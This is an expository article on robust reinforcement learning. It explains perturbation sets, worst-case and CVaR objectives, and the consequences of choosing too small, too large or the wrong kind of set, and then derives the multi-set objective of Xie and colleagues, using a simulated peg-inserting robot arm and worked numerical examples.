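# Training one reinforcement learning policy to be robust to several perturbation sets

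## Perturbation sets and worst-case training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Robust reinforcement learning deals with agents whose environment after training differs from the one they trained in. For example, a robot trained in a simulator may have more friction in its real joints or carry a heavier load. The usual remedy is to define a range of possible environments before training and look for the behavior that earns the most reward in the worst of them. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022), Xie, Sodhani and colleagues posed the problem of multi-set robustness, which replaces that one range with many.

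### Environments with a hidden context

Most of the field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (for a robot arm, its joint angles and velocities) and takes an action $a$ (a command to the joints). It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes it. The return is the total reward of a run, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards:

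$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[G]$, which averages over the randomness in both the policy and the environment.

Much of what determines $p$ does not appear in the state. Two arms with identical joint angles can respond differently to the same command because one is heavier. A contextual MDP represents such differences with a context $c$, a list of hidden parameters such as mass, friction or motor strength. Each value of $c$ has its own dynamics $p^c$ and reward function $r^c$, but the available states and actions stay the same. After deployment the agent does not observe $c$, which normally stays constant for a whole episode (one complete run of the task).

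Xie and colleagues explain their problem with a simulated seven-jointed arm that has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The near box has a small hole that fits only the smaller pegs, while the far box takes every size. An episode lasts 50 time steps, which is long enough to try only one box. The context consists of the peg's size, which runs from 0.0125 to 0.0225 in the simulator's units, and the controller's step size, a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5 on how far the arm moves for a given command. A few movements are enough to infer the step size (this kind of inference is called system identification), but only trying a box gives any information about the peg's size, and there is then no time to try the other box.

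### The worst case over one set

A perturbation set, $\Xi$, is the set of contexts that a policy must be ready for. Many papers call it an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set. For the arm it might contain every peg size between 0.014 and 0.018 combined with every step size between 0.9 and 1.1. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return it earns anywhere in the set, and robust training looks for the policy that makes this number as high as possible:

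$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{c \in \Xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, p^c}\left[G^c\right]$$

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the search for the worst environment the inner problem and the search for the policy the outer problem. The policy is chosen before the context, so a single policy has to serve the whole of $\Xi$. The probabilities of the contexts do not affect the score. The arm can safely go to the near hole if every peg in the set fits it, but if one size does not fit, a policy that always goes there gets the score of that failure, however rare that size may be in practice.

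Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave this max-min problem its modern form. Journal versions of both papers followed in 2005, Iyengar's in *Mathematics of Operations Research*. They were motivated by errors in transition probabilities estimated from data, since the best policy for the estimated probabilities can do badly under the true ones. They therefore gave each state and action a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions. Iyengar treats the problem as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an adversary who has seen it picks the distributions that are worst for it.

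When the number of states and actions is finite, a small change to the standard recursion solves this game. Working backward from the last time step, with $V_n(s)$ for the best guaranteed reward from state $s$ at step $n$:

$$V_n(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[ r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s') \right]$$

The only new part is the minimum over $p$. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's analysis, it adds only a logarithmic factor to the computation for suitable sets.

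The recursion assumes what Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in later states. A hidden context violates this assumption because one peg size governs every transition in the episode. Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish two cases. If nature (their name for the adversary) has to choose the dynamics once and keep them, the game "seems to be hard to solve". If nature may choose again at every step, the recursion solves the game and gives a pessimistic bound on the first case. For the arm, using this bound would mean planning for a peg that can change size between one movement and the next.

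### How deep reinforcement learning approximates it

A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so a table of states cannot hold its value function, and exact solutions are infeasible. Deep reinforcement learning approximates the inner minimum either by training an opponent or by sampling environments.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, took the first route. They train a second agent whose actions are forces on the body of the first. In a simulated two-legged walker, the adversary pushes on both feet, and its reward is the negative of the walker's. The walker's policy trains for some iterations while the adversary's stays fixed, and then the roles swap. The method does not use a list of masses and frictions. Pinto and colleagues expected that a policy which withstands well-aimed pushes would also withstand changes in the physics, since extra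 friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. The limit on the adversary's force plays the role of the set's size. If the limit is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. If it is too high, the adversary can always prevent the walker from succeeding, and the walker has nothing to learn from. Even a moderate limit does not guarantee smooth training. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can converge faster than the agent it attacks and produce disturbances too aggressive for stable learning.

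The sampling route is simplest when the set contains only a few environments. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) uses three hand-chosen environments for each task, such as three pole lengths for the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent acts only in the unmodified environment, but each time it updates its estimate of an action's value, it computes the value of the next state under all three pole lengths and uses the lowest. On nine simulated control tasks, the resulting policies did better than non-robust ones in perturbed environments, including those with pole lengths absent from training.

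*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) handles a continuous range of contexts by drawing many samples from a probability distribution over the simulator's parameters. It runs the current policy once in each sampled simulator, ranks the runs by return, and updates the policy on only the worst fraction. In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, policies trained on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9) fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained on the worst tenth of runs, with masses drawn from a bell curve around 6, hopped well across the whole tested range and lost almost no performance at any particular mass. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one parameter. Because the method ranks single runs, a run can also land in the worst tenth through bad luck rather than a bad context.

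Sampling can miss the true worst case, however carefully the sampled models are ranked. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that the worst case may lie between the sampled models, and that relying heavily on the most extreme samples produces unstable or overly cautious policies. Their own set contains all dynamics within a fixed statistical distance of the training simulator. Instead of searching this infinite set, they search for a single number, a temperature that weights averages toward low-value outcomes. Approximating the inner minimum was therefore still an active research problem in 2026, even for one set.

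### Between the worst case and the average

What Rajeswaran and colleagues maximize is a softer relative of the max-min objective called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of contexts. Unlike the plain minimum, it requires a probability distribution over the set, and Xie and colleagues use the uniform one. To estimate it, draw $N$ contexts from the set, sort them by return from lowest to highest, and average the first $\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor$ (the brackets mean rounding down):

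$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} G_{[i]}$$

where $G_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th lowest return.

Suppose a policy earns 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in five equally likely contexts. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the worst two contexts count, and CVaR is $(10 + 20)/2 = 15$. At $\alpha = 1$ all five count and CVaR is the plain average, 30. As $\alpha$ goes to 0 it approaches the minimum, 10. (With only five samples it already gets there at $\alpha = 0.2$, and below that the formula has nothing left to average.)

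The level can decide which policy wins. Take a second, duller policy that earns 22 in every context:

| $\alpha$ | Policy earning 10 to 50 | Policy earning 22 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 22 |

The preferred policy switches somewhere between 0.8 and 0.6. The only change is how much favorable outcomes count toward the score; the two policies and the five contexts stay the same.

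The $\alpha = 1$ end of the scale is domain randomization, a widely used method that trains a policy on randomly drawn contexts and maximizes its average return over them. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including each link's mass, each joint's damping, the puck's friction and the table's height. The simulator drew most of these once per episode and held them fixed, while sensor noise and the delay between actions varied at every step. The policy trained entirely in simulation and then performed about as well on a real arm.

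Domain randomization and robust training can use the same sampled simulators, but domain randomization optimizes the average return over all runs, while robust training focuses on the worst ones. If 2% of pucks are so heavy that the arm always fails with them, those failures barely lower the average return, so domain randomization does little to fix them if doing so lowers returns on the other 98%. Pinto and colleagues call this objective risk-neutral, and Herremans and colleagues also note that it optimizes the average case and not the worst. Peng and colleagues' result on a physical robot is strong evidence that optimizing a broad average often suffices, but it does not protect a user who has one of the heavy pucks.

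### What a perturbation can change

Peg sizes and puck masses are perturbations of the dynamics, but disturbances can enter at other points in the loop between agent and environment. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, sort them by where they enter. In terms of the arm:

- Dynamics: the same command leads to a different movement or outcome, because a link is heavier or the peg is wider than in training.
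- Actions: the policy chooses one command and the motors carry out another.
- Observations: a sensor misreports a joint angle. The arm is where it always was, but the policy acts on the wrong reading.
- Rewards: the task itself may pay differently than in training, or the agent may receive a corrupted reward signal and learn from it.

Each kind of perturbation can have its own set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), for instance, limits how far the transitions may stray from a nominal model and sets a separate limit for the rewards. A common set for observations lets every component of the observed state be wrong by up to a fixed amount. According to *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026), a single type of such distance-bounded set remains the most widely used way to model perturbations. Disturbances within a set may also be random or adversarial, and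 *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) distinguishes them both this way and by kind.

The kinds of perturbation overlap. The peg-inserting arm's step size multiplies every command, so it could count as a perturbation of either the actions or the dynamics. In another of Xie and colleagues' tasks, which uses a simulated running robot, one hidden parameter is the probability that a joint ignores its command, so a disturbance of the actions becomes part of the context. Still, Gu and colleagues observe that designers usually build a robust policy to withstand one type of disruption, which leaves it vulnerable to the others.

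### The multi-set question

Robust training usually produces one policy for one perturbation set, but a working robot faces different sets on different jobs. On one job, the operator knows the controller well but has little idea how large the pegs are; on the next, the pegs are standard and the controller is new. Training a new robust policy for each job takes a lot of resources, and a policy for one job may be wrong for another. Xie and colleagues therefore ask whether a single policy, given a description of the current set, can achieve a good worst-case return on each of many sets, including sets not used in training. In their talk slides, they contrast this with multi-task reinforcement learning, where a policy has to generalize to new contexts, whereas here it has to generalize to new sets of contexts without knowing which member of the set it will face.

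## What goes wrong when one set is fixed before training

Anyone who trains a policy against a single perturbation set has to choose the set before seeing the environment the policy will work in. The chosen set may be too small, too large or of the wrong kind.

If the training set for the peg-inserting arm stops at the largest peg that fits the near hole, the policy learns to go to the near box every time and succeeds with every peg in the set. With a slightly larger peg, it goes to the same box and fails. A policy trained on too small a set typically scores well inside the set, but its performance drops steeply somewhere outside it. The hoppers that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained on a single torso mass are the extreme case, a set with one member.

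If the designer enlarges the set to cover every peg size, the policy makes the longer trip to the far box even when the peg is small, so a set that is too large also hurts performance under ordinary conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same effect in real machines. It notes that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot (the one that matches the designer's best model) and lose speed or precision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports similar caution in walking robots, where robust agents keep a lower center of gravity and wider stability margins.

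Finally, suppose the set covers many controller step sizes but only one peg size. The arm copes with any of these step sizes but still jams on a large peg. Widening the range of step sizes does not help, because the set covers the wrong kind of perturbation, and it may make the policy needlessly cautious.

Enlarging a perturbation set makes a policy more cautious only up to a limit, which can be calculated exactly for one common type of set. This type contains all next-state distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, called the radius, of the nominal one, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Moving all the probability onto an outcome that nominally has probability $p$ requires a divergence of $\log(1/p)$. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p)$ for the rarest possible transition, the adversary can make any possible transition certain,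 so the policy plans as if the worst possible transition will happen at every step. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) calls this a worst-path problem. If the rarest transition has a probability of 1%, the limit is reached at a radius of about 4.6.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Duple Perturbation Robustness in Low-rank MDPs*, observed a milder version of this in a toy simulation. Their agent moves among four neighboring states. One gives no reward, two give high rewards but become risky when the dynamics change, and one gives a lower reward but is safe. As training went on, all the robust policies became more likely to move to the safe state, and a larger radius generally made them more conservative. They still outperformed the ordinary policy once the dynamics had changed enough.

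### The cost of a wrong size, worked by hand

*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much return a policy loses when the set is the wrong size, using a search problem simple enough to solve on paper. A goal is hidden in one of $|S|$ states. In each episode the agent ends up in one state, and if that state holds the goal, the agent returns to it in all later episodes. Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best achievable one. If the goal is at state $g$, and an exploring episode ends there with probability $\pi(g)$, the regret in this model is $1/\pi(g)$. This is also the average number of episodes it takes to find the goal.

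During training, most goals lie in a common region $S_0$, and only a small fraction $\beta$ lie outside it. After deployment the goals may be distributed differently, but at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability has moved. A robust policy minimizes its average regret under the worst such shift. Goals outside the common region are the hard ones to find, so the worst shift moves as much probability there as it can. The policy should therefore plan for the following fraction of goals outside $S_0$, which can be called the effective shift level:

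$$\bar\epsilon = \min\left\{\epsilon + \beta,\; 1 - \frac{|S_0|}{|S|}\right\}$$

The cap on the right is the level at which every state is equally likely to hold the goal. At that level, the best policy searches all states equally and its regret is the same wherever the goal is, so an adversary gains nothing from a larger shift.

The remaining question is how to divide the search. If goal $g$ has probability $q(g)$, the average regret is $\sum_g q(g)/\pi(g)$. The choice of $\pi$ that minimizes this sum makes $\pi(g)$ proportional to $\sqrt{q(g)}$, so a goal that is four times as likely gets only twice the search. For the two regions this gives

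$$\pi(g) \propto \begin{cases} \sqrt{(1-\bar\epsilon)/|S_0|} & \text{inside } S_0 \\ \sqrt{\bar\epsilon/(|S|-|S_0|)} & \text{outside } S_0 \end{cases}$$

Let 20 of 100 states be common. A policy prepared for an effective level of 0.1 gives each common state a weight of $\sqrt{0.9/20} \approx 0.212$ and each other state $\sqrt{0.1/80} \approx 0.035$. After scaling, so that the probabilities sum to one, each common state gets 3% of the search and each outside state 0.5%. A common goal then costs $1/0.03 = 33.3$ and an outside goal costs $1/0.005 = 200$. If the true level is also 0.1, the average cost is

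$$0.9 \times 33.3 + 0.1 \times 200 = 50$$

A policy prepared for 0.4 spends less of its search on the common region (38% in total, compared with 60%). Its common goals cost 52.7 and its outside goals 129. Averaging over the goals at each true level gives:

| True effective level | Policy prepared for 0.1 | Policy prepared for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 60.3 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 83.2 |

Preparing for too large a shift adds 10.3 to the policy's score, where lower is better, and preparing for too small a shift adds 16.8. Under-preparing is therefore the worse mistake here in absolute terms, though both mistakes raise the score by about 20% relative to the matched policy. The under-prepared policy scores 100, the same as an agent that searches all 100 states at random. Of the two policies, the one prepared for 0.4 is the better choice once the true level exceeds about 0.21, which is below the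 midpoint between the levels they were prepared for.

Proposition 4.1 of Ajay and colleagues gives the general formula. If $\bar\epsilon_1$ is the true level and $\bar\epsilon_2$ the level the policy prepared for, there is a shift of the true size under which the extra regret is at least

$$\left(c + \frac{1}{c} - 2\right)\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1(1-\bar\epsilon_1)\,|S_0|\,(|S|-|S_0|)}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{1/\bar\epsilon_2 - 1}{1/\bar\epsilon_1 - 1}}$$

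Swapping the two levels turns $c$ into $1/c$ and leaves the bracket unchanged (0.858 in both directions here). The asymmetry comes entirely from the square root, which grows as the true level approaches one half. Under-preparing therefore carries the larger penalty whenever the two levels add up to less than one. With levels of 0.5 and 0.8, the penalty is larger for over-preparing (10) than for under-preparing (8).

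The extremes are more lopsided. However much a policy over-prepares, its cost in this example never exceeds 100, since the most it can do is search everywhere equally. Under-preparing has no such ceiling. If one training goal in a thousand lies outside the common region and the policy prepares for no shift at all, an outside goal costs about 1,340, and the average cost at a true level of 0.4 is about 550. If training never puts a goal outside the region, the policy never looks there and the regret is infinite. (Over-preparing can still be expensive in relative terms. If every goal really does lie in the common region, searching everywhere costs 100 when 20 would do.)

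These numbers illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates for a robot arm. The model comes from meta-reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns a new task over several episodes. Over-preparing slows the policy's search, which Ajay and colleagues distinguish from the timid actions that standard robust training encourages. They did find the same pattern in simulated robots that had to locate a target or cope with wind. A policy trained for large shifts performed worse when the actual shift was small.

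### What happens when researchers vary the size

If the best set size depends on the disturbance, policies trained at different radii should perform best under different disturbances. Recent experiments that train policies at several radii and test each one under several disturbances give more evidence of harm from a set that is too small than from one that is too large.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, train policies from a fixed dataset, with no further access to the environment. Their method, ROMBRL, fits a world model (a learned simulator) to the data, then trains the policy against the worst world model within a given radius of the fitted one. They trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, then tested them with random noise added to each change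 of state, at levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A small radius was enough at the lowest noise level. At the highest, a radius of 1 was too small, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best radius grows with the noise. But they report no loss from using a large radius at low noise, so a reader could equally conclude that a large radius is always safe. Other results in the same work suggest that training against a worst case may lower scores when there is no noise. Averaged over nine tasks without noise, ROMBRL scores 92.8, while the best rival, which does not train against a worst case, scores 95.9. With noise, ROMBRL scores higher, 93.4 to 85.3. Chen and colleagues attribute the small deficit without noise to their worst-case objective. That's plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

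The sweep by Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, has a similar gap. The paper's algorithm, RFL-TV, learns to balance a pole on a cart while guarding against changes in the transition probabilities, and the radius limits how much they can change. They trained only in the unmodified environment and then disturbed it in three ways: replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, weakening the push on the cart, and changing the pole's length. To compare RFL-TV with other algorithms, they selected a radius of 0.6 for random actions and 0.5 for the other two disturbances.

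In a separate test with radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, larger radii gave higher returns. Going from 0.2 to 0.6 raised returns by about 60–160% under random actions, 30–80% under weaker pushes and 50–150% with altered poles. Ghosh and colleagues recommend a moderate radius of around 0.4 to 0.6, where they see the gains level off. However, 0.6 was the largest value they tried, so their results show that 0.2 is too small for these disturbances but not where, or whether, the policy becomes too cautious. The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is one step on their grid, with three random seeds per setting, so it is weak evidence that different disturbances need different radii.

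Other recent sweeps do show that too large a set can hurt performance. The clearest example is *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), which compares narrow, intermediate and wide ranges of randomized physics for a walking humanoid. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.345 meters per second with the narrow ranges, 0.201 with the intermediate ones and 0.265 with the wide ones. The paper attributes the larger error with the wide ranges to conservative behavior. As in the worked example, ranges that were too narrow did more harm than ranges that were too wide. The result is limited because the choice of range made little difference to sideways speed or turning, and because the policies were trained with domain randomization. A worst-case objective over the same wide ranges might well have produced more caution, but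 this comparison didn't test one.

In a medical simulation, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) trained treatment policies at radii of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, with outcomes measured in months. The best training radius rose with the test radius, so under mild shifts, policies trained at larger radii did worse than those trained at smaller ones. Robust training was still worthwhile, since policies tested at the radius they had trained for beat the non-robust policy by 7.0 to 8.7 months. Under a shift twice as large as any in training, the policy trained at the largest radius reached 25.1 months, compared with 17.5 for the non-robust policy.

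*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for several agents that have to coordinate. Under a large shift, the average return rose from 0.037 with no robustness to 0.214 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 at 0.2. Increasing the radius further improved this return little, while performance in the unshifted environment fell.

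A drop at a large radius can also come from simulator error rather than caution. Herremans and colleagues, who also rely on a learned simulator, tuned their radius by raising it from 0.01 until performance in the nominal environment collapsed. They attribute this to the larger radius pushing the policy's planning into situations where the simulator has no data and predicts poorly. They could counter the collapse by adjusting a separate threshold that restricts use of the simulator in those situations. A sweep that records only the final score would not distinguish this failure from over-caution, because both produce the same downturn.

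### A set of the wrong kind

Sweeping the radius assumes that the set varies the right things. *AffordSim* (2026) tested the choice of what to vary on a real robot that had to pick up a banana and place it on a plate. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement, but the same choice arises in both. When training varied the background and the position of the objects, four policies together succeeded in 11 of 40 trials. When it varied the background and the lighting but not the positions, they succeeded in 2 of 40. Each policy had only ten trials per setting, so the individual scores are unreliable, but none of the four did better without varied positions.

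*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Varying camera position and table height helped more than varying lighting, background or clutter on the table. Varying all five together worked best, so appearance mattered too, but a designer who had varied only appearance would have missed most of the benefit.

A set can also cover the right parameters but have the wrong shape. A range for mass and a range for motor strength may each be realistic, yet the set that combines them includes heavy robots with motors too weak to move them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible combinations can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. With a worst-case objective, a single impossible robot in the set can determine the score. Similarly, Ajay and colleagues point out that if the measure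 of distance between tasks does not reflect how they really vary, the policy has to prepare for too many tasks.

Methods that optimize an average also depend on the distribution over the set. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost no training samples fall near it. Methods that optimize the plain worst case do not have this weakness.

A set does not have to describe every disturbance in physical terms. The set that Ghosh and colleagues used is defined only by transition probabilities, with no reference to poles or pushes, and it helped against all three of their disturbances. Such general sets reduce the risk of leaving something out, but they also include changes that no real cart would undergo, which may make a policy too cautious.

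### The case for one fixed set

Using one fixed set still has advantages. It is simple, because the designer has only one range to choose and one policy to train and test. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes domain randomization as a simple idea that has worked well for moving policies from simulation to real machines. A small set can also be enough. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) randomized far fewer parameters than an earlier project and found that this made tuning more manageable and improvements faster. Varying the strength of the motors' control response brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle, so a larger set of disturbances would have added work for little gain.

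The theory is also much better developed for one set. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the learned policy's shortfall against any comparison policy, provided the set contains the true environment. If the set is too small to contain it, the guarantee no longer applies. The bound grows with the square root of the radius when the radius dominates, so too large a set weakens the guarantee. Chen and colleagues also derive how large the radius must be, given the amount of data, for the set to contain the true environment with high probability.

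In practice, such a bound may be too loose to help choose a radius. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no return can exceed 100. Yet at a radius of 10, which Chen and colleagues used in all their main experiments, their formula allows a shortfall in the tens of thousands, even if the data cover the comparison policy perfectly. The experiments support the fixed radius better than the bound does, because it worked well across their tasks without tuning.

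Other results concern how efficiently a robust policy can be learned. Ghosh and colleagues bound the regret that an agent accumulates while learning a robust policy by acting only in the nominal environment, and their bound does not grow with the number of states or actions. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* shows that when the uncertainty set's radius is small enough, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

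The guarantees for domain randomization are weaker. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that when training treats all candidate simulators alike, the known bound on the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidates. Doubling the candidates multiplies the bound by more than eight. The paper proposes fitting the range to data from the real system before training, which still gives a single distribution, but one based on better information.

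One set is hardest to beat when the designer has measured the real system, or knows from experience how far it can vary, and the range will stay the same from job to job. The treatment study draws this conclusion from its own sweep and recommends choosing the radius based on the shifts expected in deployment. Even when the shift is unknown, a mid-sized set can be enough if the task is forgiving. Ajay and colleagues compared one such set with a method that picks among several sets at deployment. The method did better on most of their tasks, but the single set did about as well when a simulated four-legged robot received a reward at every step based on its distance from the target, presumably because the robot could find its way to the target wherever it lay.

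## Writing an objective for several sets

Suppose an operator wants one policy for the peg-inserting arm that is robust on two jobs, one with only small pegs and one with pegs of every size. Several objectives fit this goal, and they can lead to different policies. For example, *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (Steimle, 2019) optimizes the average, the worst case, the largest regret and a chosen percentile over the same collection of models. The most obvious objective for the operator, the worst case over both jobs, is equivalent to training on the single set of all peg sizes.

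### The worst case over all sets

Write $J(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and let $\Xi_1, \dots, \Xi_n$ be the sets. A policy that is not told its set has to be the same policy in all of them. Its lowest worst-case return is

$$\min_{i} \; \min_{c \in \Xi_i} J(\pi, c) \;=\; \min_{c \,\in\, \Xi_1 \cup \dots \cup \Xi_n} J(\pi, c)$$

The left side takes the lowest return in each set and then the lowest of those. The right side takes the lowest return over all the same contexts at once, so the two sides are equal. This holds for every policy, so any policy that maximizes one side also maximizes the other. However many sets there are, the designer is therefore training against a single set, their union, and the policy will be as cautious as a set that large makes it.

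Xie and colleagues train their single-set baselines on the union of all training tasks, because these methods cannot use anything more specific. They observe that the resulting behavior can be overly conservative.

The argument fails once the policy knows its set, because it can then act differently in each one. The best achievable guarantee becomes

$$\min_i \; \max_{\pi} \; \min_{c \in \Xi_i} J(\pi, c)$$

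which is never lower than the best guarantee on the union. It is higher only when no single policy can do well enough on all the difficult sets. If one set contains all the others, as in the operator's two jobs, the guarantees are equal, and by this measure the policy gains nothing from knowing its set.

### Two boxes and two jobs

A made-up example shows what this measure misses. The near box gives a reward of 40 for a small peg and 0 for a large one, while the far box gives 25 for either. (In Xie and colleagues' simulation, the arm earns 1 for each time step with the peg in a hole, so 40 would mean an insertion with 40 of the 50 steps left.) Set A contains only small pegs, set B contains both sizes, and the two sets are equally likely.

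| Policy | Worst case in A | Worst case in B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always near | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Always far | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Told its set: near in A, far in B | 40 | 25 | 32.5 |

The last two policies tie at 25 when judged by the worst case over both sets, even though one of them earns 15 more on every job with small pegs. Averaging the two sets' worst cases distinguishes them. Under this average, an uninformed policy can score at most 25. If it goes to the near box with probability $q$, its worst case is $25 + 15q$ in A and $25 - 25q$ in B, which average to $25 - 5q$, so any chance of going near lowers the score.

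Averaging over sets can change the best policy even when the policy isn't told which set it faces. If set A occurs with probability $p$, always going to the near box averages $40p$, which beats the far box when $p$ is above 5/8. An uninformed policy should then choose the near box, whereas under the worst case over the union, the far box is the best choice for every $p$ below 1. A policy that knows its set averages $25 + 15p$. Its advantage over an uninformed policy is largest at $p = 5/8$, where it is about 9.4, and disappears when $p$ is 0 or 1.

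### The multi-set objective

Xie and colleagues average over sets and also give the policy its set as input. Their framework, the robust contextual MDP, extends a contextual MDP with an initial set $\Xi$ of contexts and a distribution $p(\Xi)$ from which such sets are drawn. The agent receives its set at the start of an episode and can use it as rough prior knowledge about the true context. In practice, the set is represented by a few numbers, such as a center and a radius.

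The set-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, \Xi)$ takes these numbers as an input beside the state. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\Xi \sim p(\Xi)} \left[ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi, \Xi) \right]$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi, \Xi)$ is the policy's average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the contexts in $\Xi$. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, this becomes the average of worst cases in the last column of the table.

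An average over sets may look like a retreat from robustness, since a good score on one set could make up for a bad score on another. For a sufficiently flexible policy, however, there is nothing to trade. The term for a given set depends only on what the policy does when it receives that set, so the policy can maximize each term without affecting the rest:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\left[ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, \Xi), \Xi\big) \right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\left[ \max_{\pi'} \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi', \Xi) \right]$$

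The right side is what a designer would get by training a separate robust policy for every set. The best set-conditioned policy matches each of these policies, except perhaps on sets with zero probability. The optimum doesn't depend on how likely each set is, as long as the set can occur. In the example, the best plan is near in A and far in B, whether set A comes up in half of the jobs or in one of a hundred.

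A real network has limited capacity and shares its weights among all the sets, so improving performance on one set can worsen it on another, and the probability of each set starts to matter. A rare set can have a terrible worst case and barely lower the average, just as a rare context can in domain randomization. The objective also has no term for sets that $p(\Xi)$ never produces. For new sets, Xie and colleagues rely on the network to generalize from the sets it was trained on, which the objective doesn't guarantee.

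### Return or regret

The formula above scores a policy by its return, but Xie and colleagues motivate their method with regret. In their Definition 4.2, the worst-case gap is the most return the agent can lose by acting on the wrong context among those it cannot yet distinguish using its experience. Their stated goal is to minimize the largest regret over these contexts, but their algorithm optimizes CVaR of return.

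With the payoffs used so far, this substitution is harmless. In set B, going near with a large peg forgoes 25 and going far with a small peg forgoes 15, so minimizing the largest regret also selects the far box. Now suppose the far box is so far away that it pays only 10, and that the policy has to pick one box without randomizing:

| Choice in set B | Small peg | Large peg | Lowest return | Largest regret |
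|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near box | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Far box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Max-min selects the far box because it guarantees 10. Minimax regret selects the near box, since the most it can lose there is the 10 that a large peg would have earned in the far box, while going far with a small peg throws away 30. The two criteria disagree whenever the far box pays something between 0 and 20. (If the policy may randomize, minimax regret sends it near three times out of four, with a largest regret of 7.5. Max-min still always goes far.)

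CVaR can agree with either of them. If half the pegs in B are small, the near box has a CVaR of $40\left(1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\right)$ for any $\alpha$ of at least one half. This exceeds 10 when $\alpha$ is above 2/3, so mild caution leads to the same box as minimax regret. That agreement depends on how common small pegs are. If only a tenth are small, the near box averages 4 and the far box has the higher CVaR at every level, but the regrets do not change.

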